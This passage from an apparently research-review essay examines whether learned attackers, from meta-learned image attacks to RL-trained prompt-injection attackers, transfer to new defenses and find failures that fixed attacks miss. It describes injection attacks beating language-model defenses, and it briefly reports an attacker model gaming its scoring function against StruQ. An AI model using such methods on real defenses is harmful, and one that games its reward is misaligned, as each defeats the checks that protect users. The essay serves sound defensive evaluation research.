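MAMA's single frozen optimizer also came within 0.01 points, on average, of separate optimizers trained for each of the 12 models. Training a separate optimizer for each model therefore seems to bring no benefit for this family of defenses.

One model, trained with label smoothing, accounts for a third of the total gap between MAMA and AutoAttack. AutoAttack left that model at 53.00% accuracy and MAMA at 52.60%, but a simpler attack aimed at each wrong class in turn had already reached 52.82%, so AutoAttack's result there was unusually weak. Without that model, the average gap is 0.07 points. But MAMA reached its slightly lower accuracies with about 2,000 passes through the target per image, roughly a quarter of AutoAttack's 7,400.

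Oddly, the gain over PGD steps is 0.12 points here but no more than 0.03 in the 20-step test. One possible explanation is that, with restarts, an image counts as broken if any of the 20 runs breaks it, so a rule whose runs end in more varied places can win without being stronger in a typical run. Another is that PGD's fixed step of 2/255 works poorly in a long attack, while the learned rule can shrink its steps. The comparison lacks a non-learned attack with the same starting points and shrinking steps, which would help to separate these explanations.

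#### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Yang and colleagues then applied the same optimizer to other data sets with no further training.

| Target | AutoAttack | MAMA |
|---|---|---|
| AWP, CIFAR-100 | 28.86% | 28.85% |
| Pre-training, CIFAR-100 | 28.42% | 28.38% |
| Overfitting, CIFAR-100 | 18.96% | 18.92% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.65% | 30.60% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.65% | 32.65% |

The optimizer still works on larger images, other classes and other networks. It is less clear whether the learned part contributes anything, because this test did not include ordinary PGD run from the same starting points. Yang and colleagues also list gaps of up to 10.82 points between MAMA's results and the accuracies originally reported for these models. Those gaps mostly reflect weak early evaluations, and nearly all of them also appear under AutoAttack.

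### What the design leaves out

Every target model in these experiments was adversarially trained. The experiments included no purifiers, randomized defenses or models with masked gradients. PGD already does well on adversarially trained classifiers, so the learned rule had little opportunity to improve on PGD or to fail badly.

Another problem is that Yang and colleagues trained the single-defense optimizers on images from the CIFAR-10 test set and then evaluated them on the whole test set. This overlap matters less than it might, because training on 1,000 images gave nearly the same result as training on 10,000, and a rule that processes one color value at a time has little capacity to memorize images.

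The results support the premise that attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers share structure. It is harder to tell whether four such models are a varied enough sample, because every model tested was of this same type.

### The same question for other learned attacks

Other kinds of learned attack have met other kinds of novelty:

- Generators have faced new architectures and new mechanisms. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the LTP generator transferred well to an undefended Inception-v3 but poorly to a model protected by DiffPure.
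- The generator that Yin and colleagues built to start black-box attacks can adjust to the target's answers, and still saved far fewer queries on adversarially trained models than on undefended ones.
- Meta Square Attack's search controllers trained on one robust CIFAR-10 model and kept most of their value on other robust models and data sets, which is a test of new weights, architectures and data.
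- PISmith, the attacker model of a different Yin and colleagues, faced 12 new benchmarks but the same defended model, so only its inputs were new.
- The suffixes that Chen and colleagues found with AutoInject moved to new models and new tasks at once, with unstable results on very small samples.

The search controllers transfer best, probably because their inputs describe only the attack's progress, whereas a generator depends on the features of particular networks.

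*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for images crafted on a ResNet-50 and then passed through defenses that clean the input. The attack succeeded 65.40% of the time against JPEG compression, 83.71% against a purifier network and 88.28% against purification with a diffusion model. These rates are high, and the defenses work quite differently from adversarial training. But they were fixed preprocessing steps that had not been adapted to the attack, as new defenses usually are.

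### Defenses are not a random sample

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that future defenses will come from the same distribution as past ones, because developers design defenses in response to the attacks they know. Suppose a published attack would break 60 of 100 candidate defenses. If developers test against it and release only the 40 that survive, its success rate on released defenses is zero, even though the attack and the candidates have not changed.

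Many developers train their defenses on known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a line of language model defenses trained on a varied set of known attacks in the hope that this will also protect against unseen ones. Attackers who train on known defenses likewise hope that their attacks will work on unseen defenses, but both hopes can't come true for the same pair of attack and defense.

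An attack can become much less effective once a defender has trained on similar ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a small Qwen model trained only on fixed attacks was still vulnerable to 26.0% of the attacks held back from training and 50.0% of adaptive attacks, which respond to the defense. Training on an automated attacker's output instead cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to 17.5%. The full method, which also teaches the model to reason about whether an instruction serves the user's task, cut it to 7.5%.

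In *SecPO* (2026), an attacker model writes eight candidate injections for every training example, a judge scores how far each one succeeds, and the defended model trains on the best ones. Other developers can then train their own models on the same injections without running an attacker. Defenses made this way depend on the kinds of injections that one attacker tends to write, and are likely to be strongest against the kinds it writes best.

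But developers can only select against attacks they have, so a private attacker such as OpenAI's GPT‑Red loses less effectiveness than a published one. Defenses also have to leave the model useful, and most of them modify one of a few widely used base models, whose weaknesses may survive. Learned attacks may therefore still work on later defenses, but their success on older defenses will tend to overstate their success on later ones.

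Evaluators have mostly responded by retraining the attacker. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a new attacker with reinforcement learning for every target, defended or not, to test whether a defense holds beyond the patterns in its training data. This measures the defense well, but it doesn't show whether an attacker trained on a different target would have been good enough.

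### One model behind three kinds of defense

The best evidence on new defense mechanisms comes from prompt injection. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One had no added defense, and another had SecAlign, the fine-tuning method behind the Meta-SecAlign models. The third had the paper's own defense, which changes where the model attends without changing its weights.

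A language model has many attention heads, each of which decides how much every earlier token should influence the next step. The new defense labels tokens as trusted or untrusted and gives each head a trained gate for each label. If $s_j$ is the head's ordinary score for token $j$, and $g$ is the gate value for that token's label, the head's attention to the token becomes proportional to

$$\exp(s_j)\,\sigma(g),$$

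where $\sigma(g)$ lies between 0 and 1. If a head would divide its attention equally between the user's request and an injected instruction, and the gates are 1 and 0.1, the shares change from 50% each to about 91% and 9%. Training sets only 18,432 numbers, compared with 38 million for SecAlign. Both defenses learned from the same data, so the main difference between them is the mechanism.

Shilov and colleagues used the RL-Hammer method to train an attacker against each version, then froze each attacker and tested it on all three versions. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded on 100 new injection goals. Fixed injections from the same benchmark never succeeded.

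| Attacker trained mainly against | Undefended | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95% | 27% | 5% |
| SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Attention gates | 89% | 46% | 3% |

Every attacker had also trained on the undefended model at a lower reasoning setting, so the first column is little evidence of transfer. In the other two columns, attackers succeed much less often when the defense mechanism changes. Success drops from 95% to 27% when the attacker faces SecAlign, and an attacker that beats SecAlign 85% of the time beats the gates only 10% of the time. With Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, the corresponding drops were from 99% to 4% and from 82% to 1%.

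Some of the drop occurs because the gates are hard to attack by any means. The attacker trained directly against them did even worse, at 3%, because it succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts and had little to learn from. When the targets used less reasoning, training worked better, and training against a different defense helped much more than training against none. The attacker trained on the gates succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 26% for the one trained on SecAlign and 11% for the one trained on the undefended model.

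Differences between individual attackers may be due to luck in training, even when they are as large as 30 points. Two training runs against the same SecAlign version of Llama ended with success rates of 53.6% and 87.2%.

Shilov and colleagues also tested frozen attackers on other companies' models, whose defenses are not public. An attacker trained on SecAlign succeeded on 91% of goals against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at medium reasoning effort, but on none against Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) found similarly uneven results with an attacker trained on Qwen2.5, which succeeded in 57.8% of cases against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed badly on model families trained to be more suspicious. An average success rate over such targets depends mainly on which models the researchers included.

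### A frozen attacker that beat a recent defense

The strongest positive result comes from an attacker with much harder training. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that PISmith and RL-Hammer never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, because every early attempt failed. They instead trained one attacker against GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra, checking that it had some success against each model before moving on to it. Starting from GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut success against Luna within ten tries from 87.5% to 1.4%.

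They then froze the attacker and tested it on six models not used in its training, using AgentDyn, a benchmark of realistic tasks for agents. An untrained copy of the attacker failed almost completely on all six.

| Target | Success in one try | Within ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (last training target) | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
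| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% |

On average, the attacker did slightly better against GPT-6-Luna, a newer model, than against the model it last trained on. But these averages include the group of GitHub tasks used in training, and new tasks can be much harder. Against GPT-6-Luna, the attacker's success rate within ten tries was 80.0% on the GitHub tasks and 15.0% on shopping tasks.

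The last row is the closest to a test of a new mechanism. SecOPD is a defense from Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*. During training, the model responds to an input that contains an injection, and a frozen copy of the original model scores every token $z_t$ of the response as if the injection were not there:

$$A_t=\log \pi_{\text{original}}(z_t\mid\text{clean input})-\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid\text{input with injection}).$$

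Suppose the response begins to obey the injection with a token that has a probability of 0.5 under the trained model and 0.001 under the original model. That token scores about −6.2, and training makes it much less likely. A token that serves the user's task, with a probability of 0.4 under the trained model and 0.6 under the original, scores about +0.4. Earlier methods rated the response as a whole, which is a poor guide when a model answers both the user and the attacker.

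Peng and colleagues tested SecOPD with a PISmith attacker trained from scratch against it. With ten tries per example, the attacker succeeded on 9.0% of examples, compared with 94.0% when the same model was defended with Meta-SecAlign and 97.9% when it was undefended. The frozen attacker from Yin and colleagues, which had not been trained against SecOPD, succeeded on 87.1% of examples in ten tries.

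The two figures come from different benchmarks. Peng and colleagues used short instructions with attached text, which resemble SecOPD's training data, while AgentDyn involves tools and several steps. The defense may be weaker on AgentDyn. Alternatively, the attacker trained from scratch may have had too few successes to learn from, as happened with the attention gates, and one already trained on harder targets might have done better on the short instructions too. Either way, a new attacker's failure does not establish that a defense is strong, and testing the defense with an older, well-trained attacker is a useful second check.

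The SecOPD result is less clear evidence about mechanisms. Yin and colleagues did not attack the same Qwen model without the defense, so it is unknown how much protection the defense gave. OpenAI also has not published all the protections on the models used in training, and these may include a similar defense.

### Transfer as a head start

Frozen attackers may be more useful as a starting point for search than as a finished attack. *DACE* (2026) tested an attacker trained alongside open-weight defenders on two frontier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With a single attempt, it beat its untrained version by only 1.88 and 1.87 points. When the same attacker wrote the prompts inside four automated search procedures, which supply the feedback that a single attempt lacks, its advantage was between 4.06 and 10.94 points in all eight combinations of search and target.

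Yin and colleagues continued training their attacker against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2, a model on which an untrained attacker would have had almost no successes to learn from. This raised the attacker's single-try success rate from 14.2% to 61.9%. Meta then released Muse-Spark-1.3, which it describes as more resistant to prompt injection. Without further training, the updated attacker succeeded on 45.4% of tries against the new model, compared with 6.7% for the version that had never trained on a Muse model.

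## Do learned attacks find failures that fixed attacks miss?

A learned attack can succeed on a new defense without finding anything new, because a fixed attack might have broken the same inputs. A missed failure is an input that the learned attack breaks and that no fixed attack breaks when it gets the same computation and the same number of restarts. If $S_A$ is the set of inputs that learned attack $A$ breaks, and $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the sets that $k$ fixed attacks break, the missed failures are

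$$M = S_A \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k).$$

Adding another fixed attack to the comparison can shrink $M$ but never enlarge it, so the result depends heavily on which fixed attacks the researchers chose. If the learned attack was trained on the target itself, its training queries also count as computation, since a fixed attack could have used them to search.

### What two totals can prove

Suppose a fixed attack breaks 4,000 of 10,000 images and a learned attack breaks 4,010. Robust accuracy is 60.0% under one and 59.9% under the other. Subtracting the totals gives a lower bound on the number of images that only the learned attack breaks:

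$$|S_A \setminus S_1| \ \ge\ |S_A|-|S_1| = 10.$$

The true number could be anywhere from 10 to 4,010, depending on how much the two sets overlap.

| Images that both attacks break | Only the learned attack | Only the fixed attack | Robust accuracy under both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 0 | 59.9% |
| 3,900 | 110 | 100 | 58.9% |
| 2,000 | 2,010 | 2,000 | 39.9% |

Suppose the learned attack succeeds on every image where the fixed attack does, plus ten more. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeds on those ten images, a result this one-sided in the learned attack's favor would occur about once in a thousand times. Now suppose both attacks succeed on the same 3,900 images, the learned attack alone succeeds on another 110, and the fixed attack alone on another 100. Chance could easily produce that split, but this case is more useful to a tester because running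 both attacks exposes 110 failures that the fixed attack missed, rather than ten.

Those 110 images still don't show that learning helped, because a second PGD run from new starting points also breaks some images that the first run missed. If the second run adds another 110, the learned attack has done no better than rerunning PGD. The comparison therefore needs a second run of the fixed attack as a control.

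Most of the comparisons so far report only totals. For example, Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack beats AutoAttack by an average of 0.10 percentage points, so on average it must succeed on at least about ten images in 10,000 per model where AutoAttack fails. We can't tell from the totals how many other images the two attacks disagreed on.

### Sooner, more or different

A learned attack may find the same failures as a fixed attack, just sooner. Researchers can check this by giving the fixed attack more time and seeing whether the gap closes. Meta Square Attack's lead fell from about four points at 500 queries to 0.4 at 5,000, so most of its advantage came from speed.

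If the gap remains after the fixed attack has stopped improving, the learned attack is breaking more inputs, though perhaps in the same way. One test is to halve the learned perturbation and run PGD from there. If PGD then succeeds, it only needed a better starting point, which another initialization method or more restarts might have provided.

A new kind of failure would be more valuable, because a developer who fixed every known weakness would still be exposed to it. To check for one, the developer could train the model until the fixed attacks stop working, then test whether the learned attack's examples still work. When the attacks are prompts, people can also read the successful ones and group them by strategy. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that no completely new strategy was noticed among the prompts its automated search found, though this was only a quick inspection.

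### Where gradients vanish

Gradient masking can make PGD miss many failures. Whether a learned attack can find them depends on what information it receives.

Suppose the gradient is exactly zero at every point within the budget. PGD takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and stays where it is. Xiong and Hsieh's recurrent rule starts with an empty memory and has no bias terms, so its first step gives

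$$h_1=\tanh(U\cdot 0+W\cdot 0)=0,\qquad \delta=\tanh(V\cdot 0)=0.$$

The next step has the same inputs and the same result. This holds for any values of $U$, $V$ and $W$, so training can't help. A random starting point doesn't help either, because the gradient is zero there too. Bias terms would let the rule change the image, but the rule applies the same network to each color value separately. With identical inputs, every value would change by the same amount, which only makes the whole picture brighter or darker.

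Memory helps a little if the gradient vanishes partway through. In the earlier one-number example, a first gradient of +1 moves the pixel by 0.010. If every later gradient is zero, the memory halves at each step, so the pixel moves another 0.005, then 0.0025, and so on, adding at most 0.010 in total. The rule can therefore cross a narrow flat region, but a hand-written attack that takes the sign of the same running average would keep taking full steps of 0.02 until it reached the budget.

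Output scores can carry information that the gradient has lost. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a raw score of 100 and the best wrong class a score of 60. As in the masked model that Croce and Hein examined, the probability of the correct class rounds to one, which leaves no gradient. Changing the image to raise the wrong class's score to 70 narrows the gap from 40 to 30, but the rounded probability is still one. In 32-bit arithmetic, it would not change until the gap fell to about 17. An attacker therefore needs the raw scores to follow this progress.

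| What the rule receives | When rounding hides the gradient | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the usual loss | No information | Cannot choose a direction |
| Rounded probabilities | No information until the gap is small | Long flat stretches |
| Raw scores | Still useful | Many queries |
| Success or failure | Still accurate | No information before the first success |

Square Attack uses a model's output scores and requires no training. A learned score-based attack that beats PGD on a model with masked gradients must therefore also beat Square Attack before we can conclude that it finds failures that fixed attacks miss.

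### A classifier that only looked robust

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, studied a case where PGD misses a very large number of failures. They used reinforcement learning to train the classifier rather than the attacker. The classifier chose a class for each image and received a reward of 1 if the choice was right and 0 otherwise. During training, it chose at random half of the time. The table compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of the same small network trained with ordinary supervised learning.

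| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.74% | 88.50% |
| 250-step PGD, overall size up to 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% |
| 100-step PGD, each value up to 8/255 | 13.35% | 15.76% |
| APGD-CE, from AutoAttack | 15.42% | 16.71% |
| Square Attack, from AutoAttack | 11.60% | 11.96% |

In the second row, reinforcement learning appears to make the classifier far more robust, but the advantage almost disappears in the last three rows. Zou and colleagues give the AutoAttack budget as 7.0 without naming the norm, so the drop from 55.77% to 16.71% may reflect a different budget as well as a better attack. The supervised network's results also suggest that the budgets differed, because APGD-CE left it with three times the accuracy that PGD did, although APGD-CE is normally the stronger attack. The 7.0 most likely means a limit of 7/255 per color value.

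The result still exposes masking on either reading. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, so a change of at most 7/255 in each has an overall size of at most

$$\tfrac{7}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx 1.52,$$

well within 7.0. PGD was free to find every one of those altered images and did not.

The same calculation gives a lower bound on the number of missed failures. When Zou and colleagues limited the overall size of the perturbation to 2.0, 250 steps of PGD left the classifier with 69.05% accuracy. PGD with a limit of 8/255 on each value left it with 15.76% after only 100 steps. Perturbations within that limit have an overall size of at most 1.74, so the first attack was also allowed to use them. If both tests covered the full 10,000 test images, the attack limited by overall size missed at least 5,329 failures.

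Adversarial images that PGD made on the supervised network also worked against the reinforcement-trained classifier, reducing its accuracy to 8.29%. Images made directly on the classifier in the same test left it at 48.84%. A transferred attack that works better than a direct one is a typical warning sign of gradient masking.

In this case, the gradients are small and unstable but don't vanish completely. Successive attack gradients pointed in similar directions on the supervised network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the similarity was about −0.2 on the other network, so each step partly undid the one before. Zou and colleagues attribute PGD's failure to these changes in direction. That can't be the whole explanation, because PGD with sign steps uses gradients from the same network and works well.

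A recurrent rule might do well here because it can average out reversals and shorten its steps, but Zou and colleagues didn't test one. If such a rule reduced accuracy from 55.77% to 20%, it would seem to have found thousands of new failures, even though ordinary PGD with a different step rule had already reduced accuracy below 20%.

Reinforcement learning seemed to add some real robustness when combined with adversarial training. Accuracy under APGD-CE was 36.27%, compared with 24.87% for supervised adversarial training. Accuracy under Square Attack was lower, at 32.41%, so the gradient attacks probably still missed some failures. On CIFAR-100, supervised adversarial training had slightly higher accuracy under APGD-CE.

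### Learning against randomized scores

Some defenses add noise to the scores instead of hiding the gradient. Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested one such defense on three classifiers of German traffic signs, using an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker changed one pixel at a time, up to 32 of the 1,024 in a picture. It lost one point per change, gained ten if the classifier mislabeled the picture and lost ten if it ran out of changes.

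Bakos and colleagues trained four attackers, each with different information. One received only the predicted label, one received all the scores, and one received only the score of the predicted class. The fourth was trained against the defense, which gives the true score for the predicted class but replaces the others with random numbers that add up to the right total.

By the end of training, the four success rates were within one or two points of each other on every classifier, at about 74% on ResNet18, 83% on DenseNet121 and 73% on MobileNetV2. The noise slowed the attacker at first but gave little lasting protection. This makes sense because the reward depends only on the label, which the defense leaves unchanged.

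The noise even seemed to help the attacker on a few types of sign. On one class, the MobileNetV2 attacker did about 16 points better with noise than with accurate scores, and up to 30 points better than with labels alone. Bakos and colleagues suggest that the noise acted like extra training, but the gains could also be luck. Across 43 classes and three classifiers, the noisy setting was best by at least a point in only seven of 129 cases. The label-only setting was best in 17, although that attacker had the least information. Repeated training runs would help show whether the effect is real.

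The experiment shows that learning from outcomes can get past randomized scores, but it doesn't show that a fixed attack would fail, because Bakos and colleagues didn't include one. A simple random search could also use the label or the one accurate score. The experiment's success rates count every attempt made during training, including early failures, so they probably understate how well the trained attacker works.

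### Twelve defenses for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* covers a much wider range of defenses. Its researchers attacked 12 published defenses for language models, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For each defense, the researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work from four types:

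- In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model writes a prompt, sees the target's reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions for each input, and GRPO then updates its weights.
- The search attack keeps a pool of prompts and asks a language model to improve the best ones, without changing that model's weights.
- The gradient attack is GCG.
- More than 500 people also took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

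The reinforcement learning attack was tested against only four of the 12 defenses. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, which adds an optimized instruction to the prompt, and on 100% against circuit breakers. It also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data, and against DataSentinel. DataSentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and treats the input as an attack if the model fails.

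RPO is the only defense tested against both the trained attacker and another automated attack, GCG. The trained attacker succeeded on 98% of requests and GCG on 96%. Only the trained attacker succeeded on somewhere between 2% and 4% of all requests, which doesn't suggest that learning uncovered a large new set of failures.

#### What adapting achieves without learning

The search attack targeted the defenses for agents on 80 cases from AgentDojo. The table compares its success rate, with up to 800 queries per case, to that of the benchmark's fixed template.

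| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro: template | Search | GPT-5 Mini: template | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Sandwich | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A trained attacker that also reached 75% would look like a major advance over the template, even though the search can do as well without any training on attacks. On Meta-SecAlign, which had reported an attack success rate of 2%, the search reached 96%.

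Attacks on MELON give the cleanest measurement of how much adapting to a defense helps. This defense runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as the result of an injection. On a Llama model, the search for attack prompts succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how MELON works. Once the researchers gave it the paper and implementation details, without changing any model's weights, it found prompts that made the agent behave differently in the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

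The reinforcement learning attacker had the same kind of help. It received the methods section of each defense's paper, and the researchers wrote a separate scoring function for each defense. It also saw the target's replies between rounds. Its high success rates therefore combine the effects of knowledge, feedback and training. Running the same number of sessions with the weights frozen would isolate the effect of training, but the study doesn't report such a test.

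Some evidence suggests that training mattered against DataSentinel. The attacker's early prompts failed and scored poorly. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that exploited details of the defense. Its score rose more gradually against other defenses.

The attacker also learned to exploit the scoring. Against StruQ, it repeated a phrase many times because this made the target more likely to echo it, which raised the score without revealing anything important about the defense. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out such cases, and any count of missed failures for language models needs the same check.

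#### Failures that people found

The study's strongest evidence of missed failures comes from its human participants. At least one participant succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of task, model and defense, while the search succeeded on 69% of them and failed on about nine.

The comparison favored the human participants, because up to 500 people worked on each case and the search ran only once. Running the search several times might have closed much of the gap. Three participants tried all 29 cases. The best of them succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison did not include the trained attacker.

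### When fixed prompts beat a trained attacker

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* reports mixed results. The study used a separate attacker for each target, with a method based on AutoInject. The researchers had difficulty reproducing AutoInject's results in their setting, and its published examples are mostly gibberish. Their own ordinary, handwritten injections succeeded 82–88% of the time on the same targets, so they showed the attacker four examples at a time from a pool of 16 handwritten ones.

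This is only mild evidence against AutoInject itself, because AutoInject attacks agents that use tools, whereas the attackers here only had to make a model start its reply with a fixed word. But human-written text does account for much of the attackers' 91–100% success rates on undefended models.

The study compares two defenses. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to have the same internal activations just before its response, whether or not the prompt contains an injection. BCT trains the model to give the response it would have given without the injection. The table shows success rates on the same benchmark for fixed templates (averaged over four types) and for the trained attackers (with eight tries per example).

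| Model | ACT: templates | ACT: trained | BCT: templates | BCT: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% | 63.0% | 1.0% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 59.3% | 2.5% | 94.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0% | 96.3% | 3.1% | 98.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2% | 49.5% | 17.8% | 42.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3% | 37.0% | 27.6% | 57.4% |

On the Qwen and Gemma models, the trained attackers found failures that these templates missed. Extra tries can't explain the difference, because eight independent tries at a success rate of 0.7% would succeed at least once only about 5% of the time, far below 59.3%. However, the templates are a weak baseline. Each attacker collected about 19,200 responses from its target during training, and a search with that many queries might have found many of the same failures.

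Extra tries could easily explain the much smaller gap on Phi-4-reasoning with ACT. On GPT-OSS-20B with ACT, the trained attacker did worse with eight tries than the average template did with one. The study splits the benchmark's 208 examples into 100 for training the attacker and 108 for testing it. The attacker broke 32 of the training examples and 40 of the test examples, 72 in total. The templates' average success rate on all 208 was 39.3%, so at least one template broke 82 or more. If the attacker and the templates were run on the same 208 examples, that template broke at least ten that the attacker missed.

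In the jailbreak tests, fixed attacks beat the learned attacker by an even wider margin. Prewritten jailbreaks succeeded on 51% of harmful requests to Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, while a trained attacker succeeded on 36%, despite having 40 attempts at each request. The attacker had trained on 15 requests because the researchers found that training on 100 was less efficient and gave poorer results. Testing this defense only with the trained attacker would have overestimated its robustness.

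### What a failed attack is worth

How much a failed attack says about a defense depends on how likely the attack was to succeed if the defense was weak. Let $q$ be the probability, before the test, that the defense has a serious weakness, and $p$ the probability that the attack would find it. After the attack fails, the probability of a weakness is

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{q(1-p)+(1-q)}.$$

If $q$ is 50% and the attack finds 90% of such weaknesses, a failed attack lowers that probability to 9%. If it finds only 30%, the probability is still 41%. A trained attacker can have a low $p$ for reasons that have little to do with the defense, such as too few early successes, a poor scoring function or an unlucky training run.

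The October 2026 defense in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* is a good test case because its evaluation includes some useful controls. The developers add injections to records of agents using tools, then let the model respond, and it sometimes makes mistakes. A stronger model explains why the correct action is better than the mistakes, and the developers train the defended model on the explanation and the correct action.

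RL-Hammer then trained a separate attacker against each model for 20 passes through the data. The figures are averages over two training runs, measured on 100 InjecAgent cases.

| Target | Success after 20 passes | Highest during training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, undefended | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, self-reflection | 17.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, undefended | 59.5% | 68.0% |
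| Qwen3-8B, self-reflection | 17.0% | 21.5% |

The developers also trained two weaker versions of the Qwen defense on the same attacked records. RL-Hammer succeeded 65.0% of the time when the explanations left out the model's mistakes, and 60.0% when there were no explanations. The attack can therefore defeat models similar to the defended one, which makes its failure against the full defense more meaningful.

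The attack on Meta-SecAlign was still improving when training stopped, so 69.5% may be well below what RL-Hammer can achieve with the 40 passes that Wen and colleagues used. Success against the self-reflection version of Llama peaked at 26.5% after 13 passes and then fell to 17.5%, so more training might not help there. But 26.5% is the fairer estimate, because a real attacker would keep the best version of the attack rather than the last one.

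RL-Hammer also wasn't designed to exploit this defense's most obvious weakness. The Qwen version depends on reasoning before it acts, and when the developers turned reasoning off, the success rate of a fixed attack on AgentDojo rose from 1.05% to 14.33%. An attack that adapts to the defense would try to disrupt the reasoning, but the main adaptive tests use only RL-Hammer, whose reward depends on whether the injection works.
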